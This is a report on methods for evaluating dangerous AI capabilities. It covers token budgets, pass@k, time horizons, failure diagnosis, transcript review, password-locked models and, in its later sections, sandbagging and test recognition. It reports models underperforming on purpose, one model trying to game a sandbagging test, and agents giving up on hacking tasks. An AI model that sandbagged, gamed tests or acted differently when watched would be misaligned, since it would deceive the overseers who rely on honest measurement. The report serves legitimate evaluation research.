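To choose a token budget for a long task, an evaluator needs to know how token use grows with task length. AISI studied this with 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task, it plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it against the time the task takes a human. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task.

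These two statements are inconsistent if tokens rise with human time to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. An hour-long task takes 60 times as long as a one-minute task, so it would need between $60^{0.7} \approx 18$ and 60 times as many tokens. Going from thousands to millions is a factor of about 1,000, which requires an exponent of about 1.7. Even the smallest such increase, from just under 10,000 tokens to 1 million, requires an exponent above 1.1.

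AISI doesn't state which variable it regressed on which. If it predicted human time from tokens, a 60-fold increase in time for a 1,000-fold increase in tokens gives an exponent of 0.59. That is closer to the reported range, and a looser reading of "thousands" and "millions" brings it within the range. However, AISI's wording and plot both suggest that it predicted tokens from time.

The direction of the regression matters because the points are widely scattered. The slopes of the two regressions multiply to $r^2$, the share of variation that the relationship explains. If regressing tokens on time gives an exponent of 0.8 and $r^2$ is 0.5, regressing time on tokens gives an exponent of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Inverting that second fit to predict tokens gives an exponent of 1/0.625 = 1.6, twice the original, from the same data.

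The exponent changes the token budget a lot for long tasks. The cyber range that takes an expert 20 hours needed at least 30 million tokens. Scaling that figure to a 100-hour task gives 93 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7, 150 million with 1.0, and about 460 million with 1.7.

Even with the correct exponent, the fitted line would estimate only the minimum number of tokens needed for success. Each point in AISI's data comes from the success that used the fewest tokens across 11 models (20 for METR's tasks), so a typical success uses more. The data also exclude tasks that no agent solved. If the missing long tasks are those that need the most tokens, the fitted line is too shallow. AISI warns that it has tested the relationship only in cyber and software, and that the relationship may change as models become more efficient.

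### What a small number of runs can show

The horizon describes average success over many tasks. For someone planning an attack, the more relevant question may be how often a model succeeds at one task if it gets several attempts. If the evaluator makes $n$ runs and $c$ succeed, the standard estimate of pass@k is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no success. With three successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 91.7%. A more obvious method is to put the observed 30% into $1-(1-p)^5$, which gives 83.2%. That method underestimates pass@5 on average, which makes the model look safer than it is. The estimator above is unbiased, but it can't be used when $k$ is larger than the number of runs.

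Pass@k also has to be estimated from repeated runs on each task, because models with the same average success rate across tasks can have very different pass@k. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task would solve about 99.5% of them given 50 attempts at each. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others has the same average, but would still solve only 10% with 50 attempts.

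When every run fails, the estimated pass@k is zero for every $k$, which looks more reassuring than it is. To find the highest success rate that $n$ failures leave open at 95% confidence, set the probability of all of them failing to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For five failures in five runs, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. The next table also shows what that success rate would mean for an attacker with ten attempts.

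| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Attacker's chance with ten attempts at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |
| 584 | 0.5% | 5% |

At \$280 per attempt, the 584 runs in the last row would cost about \$164,000 for a single task. Few evaluators will pay that much, so they need other evidence, such as logs of how far each attempt got. Spreading the runs over many tasks helps them estimate the average success rate. A hundred failures, five on each of 20 tasks, show that this average is probably below 3%, but one of those tasks could still have a success rate of 45%.

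To estimate a suite's average, more tasks are usually worth more than more runs. With $m$ tasks and $r$ runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{m\,r},$$

where $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the success rate varies between tasks and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much results vary between runs on the same task. With plausible values of 0.16 and 0.09, five runs on each of 30 tasks give a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. One run on each of 60 tasks gives 6.5 points, with 60 runs instead of 150.

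Kwa and colleagues allow for both kinds of variation with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. They draw task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculate the horizon. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The error is largely shared between models, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

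METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its enlarged suite in January, and the new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. But those intervals are wide, and Lee reports that METR staff have warned against reading too much into the newest estimates. One of them, David Rein, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR's intervals also treat each task's human time as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks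 remains untested. If they did, those tasks look too short, and the trend itself could be wrong.

For a capability threshold, this uncertainty matters more than the stability of the trend. A threshold is a fixed level, so even an evaluator who has the right growth rate will misjudge when a model crosses it if their estimate of the model's capability is off by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is an error of almost six months.

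### Saving runs

Evaluators rarely have enough capacity to test everything. METR warns that it may not publish a model's horizon until some time after release, or may skip the model entirely. Evaluators can save runs with *adaptive item selection*, which educational testers use to match each question to the test-taker. The model starts with a task of medium length, then gets a longer one if it succeeds or a shorter one if it fails. The evaluator refits the curve after each result and stops when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough.

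This saves runs because a task that the model nearly always solves reveals little about its limit. In the logistic model, the information from one run is

$$I = \beta^2\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is greatest when $p$ is one half. A task with a 95% success rate gives only 19% as much. Cost shifts the best choice towards shorter tasks. With a slope of 0.6, a task half as long as the horizon gives 91% of the maximum information, and if AISI's exponents are right, it needs only 50–62% of the tokens.

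The savings are limited, because fifty runs on fifty different tasks, all exactly at the horizon, would still leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction, even if the slope and the human times were known. Using tasks of only one length also makes the slope, and therefore the 80% horizon, hard to estimate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the first version of METR's horizon paper, mentions earlier work by Song and Flach that used item response theory to design efficient benchmarks. But task difficulties learned from older models may not hold for a new one, particularly one that solves long tasks its predecessors couldn't. To support a claim that a model is below a capability threshold, the evaluator should run the hardest tasks even if they add little to the horizon estimate, because a single success on them would refute the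 claim.

Evaluators can also save money by running a model at small compute budgets and forecasting its result at a larger one. AISI is developing methods for this, but in July it still listed as an open question whether such forecasts are possible.

Its own figures allow one rough test. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, and the tokens needed rose with human time to the power 0.7 to 1.0, a budget 20 times larger should make the horizon 20 to 72 times longer. AISI measured an increase of about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. The forecast is too high by a factor of 3 to 10, probably because models also fail long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

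Forecasts can also be too low. The 20-hour cyber range would have shown no complete successes at 10 or 20 million tokens, so a forecast based only on complete successes would have stayed at zero. Counting milestones would have given some warning.

An evaluator can measure a forecasting method's accuracy on runs that have already finished. For each older model, the evaluator hides everything after 5 million tokens, forecasts the success rate at 50 million, and compares the forecast with the actual result. The errors give a realistic margin for the next forecast if the next model behaves like the earlier ones. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a method tuned on older models will tend to underestimate their success rates, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. It is therefore worth running the new model on at least a few of the hardest tasks at the full budget.

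### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results for public models, published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR now has an index called MCI alongside time horizons, and the update includes appendices on its model of the index, its estimates of task difficulty, and diagnostics for the horizons.

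Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers reportedly considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

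These additions address the shortage of hard tasks, but they make the horizon more dependent on estimated human times and graders' opinions, so diagnostics become more important. Fithian had recommended in October that people read horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks grow to include longer tasks. As a simple check, evaluators can plot the actual success rate in each band of task lengths against the fitted curve, then refit the curve without the longest band. If the horizon changes greatly, it depends on a handful of tasks.

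### Criticism of horizon measures

According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph* in Transformer, METR's chart often comes with the message that AI models are improving so fast they may soon replace a large proportion of human knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if its results carry over from self-contained software tasks to most other work.

Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks in their suite but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. They acknowledge that progress could still be meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do. Even within software, the rate of progress depends on the tasks. For models from 2024 onwards, horizons doubled about every 143 days on METR's suite and about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because SWE-bench Verified's annotators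 had underestimated how long the easiest tasks take.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that there is no good vertical axis for a chart of AI capability. Claims that a new model is a big leap or that progress is exponential need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and benchmark scores don't provide one.

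Fithian's flat region shows that the horizon has this problem too, since a tenfold increase can be easy or hard depending on where it starts. A defender can reply that hours are meaningful even if they aren't equal steps of capability. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do a specialist's week-long job doesn't need to know how much more capable it is than the last model. Lewis's objection is stronger against claims about acceleration. For example, Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR estimated Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. The comparison means little unless a point on that index represents the same improvement before and after that date.

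Naam's main argument is that horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He uses internal data to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He compares these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score from Epoch AI, using the rule that a five-point increase in the index doubles the 80% horizon. The index-based estimates are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure, or about nine hours for OpenAI.

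Much of this gap may come from different ways of measuring human time. METR times people from outside a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's own comparison. If OpenAI's times reflect the speed of its researchers, adjusting for this difference would reduce the gap from 33-fold to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold but argues that it isn't enough to explain the gap. His nine-hour figure is also partly an extrapolation, since the METR chart he uses reaches only four hours at 80% success, for Claude Mythos Preview.

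The success rates in OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), offer a check. They are OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. The last two columns come not from OpenAI but from drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates, assuming that every task in a band takes the band's geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 for the other.

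| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace of the benchmark trends. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's claim that it has grown much more slowly than forecasts predicted. However, both 80% values are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than any in the table. Because the published percentages are rounded, the March value could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October value from 12 to 21. On this evidence, agents have become much better at long research tasks, but it is unclear whether they have become more reliable at short ones.

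Length is only part of what makes real work hard for a model. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of these differences may reflect the length of the tasks. People also choose which tasks to give an agent, so the rates can change as people become more ambitious or more careful in their choices.

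Such records of real use are a necessary check on a benchmark horizon when the threshold concerns AI research, because much of that work requires judgement. Naam's discount is harder to justify in cyber offence. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked and can try again, so conditions are closer to the benchmark's. Dividing a measured cyber horizon by 33 to allow for the messiness of office work could make a dangerous model look safe.

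## Finding and removing accidental causes of failure

A success rate or time horizon counts every failed run against the model, whatever caused the failure. Before relying on such a figure, the evaluator has to find out how many failures came from the set-up and remove their causes. (Models that fail on purpose need different checks.)

### A procedure for sorting failures

METR described a procedure for this in March 2024. It aims for a score that reflects what people could get the model to do with moderate extra work, without requiring the evaluator to do all that work first. METR called its advice informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

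The evaluator begins with *basic elicitation*. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it doesn't already, and use the versions of the model and scaffold that perform best. A new model that handles tools noticeably worse than its predecessor probably needs more basic elicitation.

The evaluator then divides the tasks into a development set and a test set, uses only the development set to improve the prompts, tools and scaffold, and takes the final score from the test set. Otherwise, the prompt could end up containing hints about the test tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an extreme case in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The prompt for one agent in the benchmark's official code included real benchmark tasks as worked examples, and the researchers noticed only after they had finished running the agent.

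Next, the evaluator reads the failed development runs and sorts them by cause. A *spurious* failure has a cause unrelated to the model's ability, and a small fix would remove it on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions. A *real* failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also described *tradeoffs*, in which a fix for one task could cause failures on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to check less may cause mistakes on other tasks.

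Bad habits are the hardest failures to classify as spurious or real. METR's guidance was to call a habit spurious if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, another model could learn to recognise it, and its errors are mostly in one direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a correctable habit, while one that errs in both directions is probably bad at judging difficulty.

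The evaluator repeats this cycle until no spurious failures remain on the development set and they have addressed every other major cause of failure, or at least the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set and count real failures as failures. For each spurious failure, they can fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and continue it, or count the run as a success.

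The way an evaluator handles spurious failures can change the score a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 test runs succeed, 35 fail for real reasons and 25 fail for spurious ones. Counting the 25 as successes gives 65%. Leaving them out gives 40/75, or 53%, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. If the evaluator fixes the causes and reruns the 25, and ten succeed, the score is 50%. Rerunning gives the most accurate figure, but the evaluator can skip it if even 65% would be safely below the threshold.

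Finally, the evaluator allows a margin for improvements that others may find later, and states that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. METR suggested checking these judgements afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

Evaluators still work this way, with better software for reading the runs. AISI has published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. When McFadyen and colleagues studied inference compute, they reran every trajectory in which a single model call hit its 90-minute timeout, so their final scores don't include failures from these timeouts.

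### Common causes and their signs

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* shows how common these problems can be. AISI examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages suggested that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn.

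A filter like that can hide a large part of a model's capability. If an agent succeeds in 35% of all attempts and the filter blocks another 30%, the agent succeeds in half of the attempts that the filter doesn't block. Without the filter, its success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how hard the blocked tasks were.

Each cause tends to leave signs in the transcript:

| Cause | What the transcript shows | What to try |
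|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An apology, or a switch to harmless side work | A version of the model without refusal training |
| Tool error | "Command not found", or the same failed call many times | Install the tool or correct its description |
| Timeout | The run stops in the middle of useful work | Raise the limit and rerun |
| Lost context | The model repeats finished work or forgets a password it found | Better summaries, or a file for notes |
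| Giving up early | The model calls the task impossible with most of its budget left | Show the remaining budget and ask for another approach |
| Wrong answer format | The right answer appears, but the grader rejects it | State the format or correct the grader |
| Poor prompt | Different runs follow different reasonable readings of the task | Rewrite the instructions |

Poor prompts are easy to miss because a model's instructions come from several places. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes conflicts between instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the system prompt. In one case, a benchmark's instructions about when to abstain conflicted with the scaffold's prompts, which lowered accuracy.

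A problem that appears in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since agents often recover from problems such as tool errors. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first comparing how often the problem appears in failed and successful runs. If tool errors occur in 60% of failures and 55% of successes, they probably explain little. If they occur in 60% of failures and 10% of successes, they may explain a lot, but the gap could also arise because harder tasks require more tool calls and so produce more errors. The evaluator can test whether the errors caused the failures by fixing the tool and rerunning the same tasks.

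Agents sometimes fail because the task itself is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench (also called TAU-bench). They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the grader should have accepted each answer, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 tasks: nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

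When Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original test had captured only about half of the agents' capability. This goes further than their evidence. The two averages imply that agents reliably completed less than 2% of the flawed tasks, so removing half of the test was almost certain to double the score. The result shows how well agents do on sound tasks, but not whether they could complete the 25 flawed ones if someone repaired them.

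### Reading thousands of transcripts

AISI says many of its 6,390 transcripts are as long as a novel. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it couldn't read every transcript by hand, so it built a system in which language models review them. Researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other groups describe how to do this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

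One recommendation is for people to read a sample of transcripts first. Useful ones include runs that ended close to a limit, tasks with very different results across attempts, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one. Reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts lets the evaluator cover more of them.

In the researchers' worked example, agents scored unexpectedly low on hacking tasks. The researchers read some of the failures and found that agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but models refused in many other ways, so the search missed some clear refusals.

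The researchers therefore had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). The reviewer read whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the reviewer sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading the attempt, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

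Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to have the reviewer give an explanation before the grade and cite the relevant lines, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. They also suggest splitting long transcripts into parts, though this won't work if the evaluator is looking for an inconsistency across the whole attempt.

No single accuracy figure applies to all automated reviewers. Dubois and colleagues report promising results for explicit signs and less certain ones for subtle behaviour. Reviewers can also favour longer answers, or answers from models similar to themselves. The evaluator has to compare each reviewer with human judgements on the specific question being reviewed, and repeat the comparison after changing the reviewing model. METR combined three detection methods in its evaluation of GPT-5. Evaluators can use disagreements between methods to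 choose which transcripts a person should read.

The human check must include transcripts that the reviewer did not flag. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked a sample of flagged transcripts, which measures how many flags are correct but not how many cases the reviewer missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 failed runs are refusals, and the reviewer catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the other runs. It flags 80 refusals and 45 other runs, so more than a third of its flags are wrong, and it misses 20 refusals.

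If the human check has measured both error rates, the evaluator can correct the total. With a flagged share $f$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, the estimated true share is

$$\frac{f-a}{d-a} = \frac{0.125-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 10\%.$$

This corrects the count but doesn't identify the missed runs, which the evaluator would need to find in order to rerun them.

Kirgis and colleagues defend automated review against the objection that it replaces one unreliable measurement with another. They argue that finding a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. Review also takes fairly little compute, because a reviewer reads the text a few times, whereas a scaffold may resend it at every call. Their argument holds for a crashed tool or an open refusal, but it is less convincing when the reviewer has to judge whether an abandoned line of attack would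 have worked. That judgement can take as much skill as the attack, so an evaluator needs specialists for such cases. AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### What the remedies gain

Fixing tools and graders can produce large gains for little effort. In the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some cases, and adding missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict grader caused a 17% underestimate on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark.

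A scaffold that works better for one model may work worse for another. Kirgis and colleagues report that developers' training can make models perform worse in open-source scaffolds. METR also found that GPT-4o and o3 scored higher in its old system than in Inspect. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore test both in at least two scaffolds, and report each model's best result as well as both models' results in a shared scaffold.

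Developers can remove most refusals by supplying a *helpful-only* version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. This can directly raise the success rate by no more than the share of runs that ended in refusal, so by at most ten percentage points for the AISI agent that refused in 10% of attempts. Helpful-only versions can also be less capable, as Anthropic suspected of the one it used to test Mythos 5.1. It is worth running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty to see whether the helpful-only version has lost any ability.

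Examples in the prompt can show the model the expected format or a good approach, and they need no special access. Fine-tuning trains the model on successful examples, which changes the model itself. To compare such methods properly, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know.

### Hiding a capability and trying to recover it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden performance without the password. Since the password restored the model's full performance, they could measure how much each method had missed.

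On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but never recovered its full performance, however many examples were used.

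Reinforcement learning can work without good examples if the evaluator can recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often recovered most of the hidden performance if the model started from reasonable examples. Reinforcement learning can fail if the model never produces a good answer to reward. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), training on examples recovered a strongly locked capability that reinforcement learning had failed to recover.

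*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of methods on larger models. Prompting was unreliable. Reading transcripts misled the testers because some harmless oddities looked suspicious and the locked models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Training on one correct example from the evaluation task recovered full performance in every locked model. Training the model not to refuse didn't work, nor did training on tasks where it was already doing its best.

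That last result seems to conflict with the 2024 study, in which unlocking one capability often unlocked others, even those with a different password. The results probably differ because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on tasks where the model was underperforming. An evaluator should therefore use examples from the dangerous task itself, or from something very close to it, because general practice at following instructions may not unlock the hidden capability.

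These experiments support fine-tuning, but Taylor and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may recover capability more readily from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms for other reasons. Their tests also had clear correct answers, unlike a long attack on a network. Most importantly, good demonstrations may not exist for the tasks that matter most, because nobody can write one for an attack that no human has completed, even if the model might be capable of it.

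Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. In the 2025 study, training sometimes improved models that had no hidden ability. One training example is unlikely to teach a model much chemistry, but ten thousand could. Whether the ability is new matters when the claim covers attackers who can only write prompts. For attackers who can fine-tune the model themselves, the higher score is the relevant one, even if the training taught the ability.

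### What outside evaluators need and what they get

Many of these remedies require the developer's cooperation. An outsider with ordinary access can improve the prompts and scaffold, but usually can't switch off the provider's filters or obtain a helpful-only version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access:

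| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, a helpful-only version, filters that evaluators can switch off | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to the model's internal workings | More than 20 business days |

Higher levels also include more information about training, safeguards and the developer's own tests. With AL1, evaluators can remove refusals and read the reasoning behind a failure, but they need AL2 to use the strongest method in the hidden-capability experiments. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today, and note that some have already offered parts of it. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with AL3 access.

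The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build scaffolds for the model or rerun failed tests, both central parts of the METR procedure. If one round of running, reading and fixing takes a working day, a team gets about five rounds in a week and 20 in 20 business days.

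Developers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The model may also change during the test, so that evaluators assess a version nobody will use. Charnock and colleagues address the security concerns with controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. These measures don't stop the model from changing, so evaluators should rerun at least the hardest tasks on the final version.

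A developer can also share what it learned from its own tests. OpenAI, for example, assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement takes little effort and could expose a large elicitation gap, but its reliability depends on the developer's honesty and on how hard its staff tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

### When to stop

No one can prove that elicitation is complete, because an untested prompt or tool could still work even after many methods have failed. The evaluator can only collect evidence that a large gap is unlikely.

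In its 2024 procedure, METR suggests testing the evaluation team by running the whole process on a model with a known score and on a password-locked model, which has a deliberately hidden capability. If the team can't recover that capability, its failure to find one in the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks one. The team shouldn't know beforehand which model has the hidden capability, or it may try harder on that one.

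Reading a random sample of the remaining failures also helps, but if a reviewer reads 30 and finds no spurious ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the spurious share is still about 10%. The reviewer should therefore read every failure on the few tasks that would decide whether the model crosses the threshold.

Evaluators often stop when new fixes no longer raise the score. If all the fixes were of the same kind, this is weak evidence that no accidental causes of failure remain. Twenty rewordings of a prompt might not improve the score of a locked model that one training example would unlock. The evidence is much stronger if better tools, a helpful-only version, larger token budgets and fine-tuning on good examples have all stopped helping.

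A second, independent team can provide a further check. It is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes if it builds its own scaffold before seeing their work. Suppose the first team measured 30% and the second reaches 45% on the same tasks with the same token budget. The first team's score was still 15 points too low when it judged that it had finished removing accidental failures, so the next time it claims that a model is below a threshold, it should allow for an error at least that large.

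## Deliberate underperformance, test recognition and cheating

Better tools and prompts fix unintended failures, but a model's own behaviour can also make its score wrong. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes the score too low, while undetected cheating usually makes it too high. A model that recognises it is being tested may score too low or too high, because it may hold back, look for a shortcut, or try harder than it would for an ordinary user.

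### Sandbagging on request and unprompted

Most of the evidence that models can sandbag comes from experiments in which researchers told them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes the study that introduced the term. The researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then failed questions that it answered correctly under other instructions, which showed that it could choose which questions to fail when told to do so.

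Another study described in the critique came closer to spontaneous sandbagging. The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse with this warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. The researchers had not told it to fail, but they had given it both a motive to do so and the score threshold.

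Models that reason well seem to be better at deliberately underperforming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on MMLU and then asked the models to score at a chosen level. Those with stronger reasoning and instruction-following sandbagged more readily. This is to be expected, because a model can't reliably score 40% on request unless it knows which answers are right.

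Programming may be an exception. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models stated in their reasoning that they would underperform but still wrote correct code. This offers only limited reassurance about cyber tests, where a model can fail by stopping early.

Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect even for people looking for it. Taylor and colleagues ran their experiments as a game between two teams. One team supplied five models, two trained to underperform on certain tests and three harmless ones with distracting quirks. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as underperforming deliberately. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly,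 slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing. However, the first team had trained its models to conceal their underperformance, so a model that learned to underperform by accident might be easier to catch.

There is much less evidence of models sandbagging unprompted. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, relays AISI's finding that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. In a later case that is harder to classify, Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, it was wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of those samples. A model that guesses wrong can still distort its score, in a direction the evaluator can't easily predict.

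### How often models recognise a test

Researchers can measure test recognition by asking the model directly. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

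Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

These values depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Differences between the models that wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed. Also, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task.

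Evaluators therefore also count how often a model brings up the possibility in its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates from Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, and from a simulation in which models continued real coding sessions from inside OpenAI:

| Setting | Model | Runs that voice awareness of a test |
|---|---|---:|
| Apollo's tests, xhigh effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
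| Apollo's tests, xhigh effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, max effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding sessions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding sessions | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding sessions | Several models | 0.76% |

The last row is a false-alarm rate because those sessions were real work. Rates can also be low in tests, as in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), where 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. The rate probably depends on how much the task looks like a trap, and a capture-the-flag challenge looks very much like a test.

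All these rates are lower bounds on test recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 and adds that the model doesn't always verbalise it.

### Whether more reasoning increases recognition

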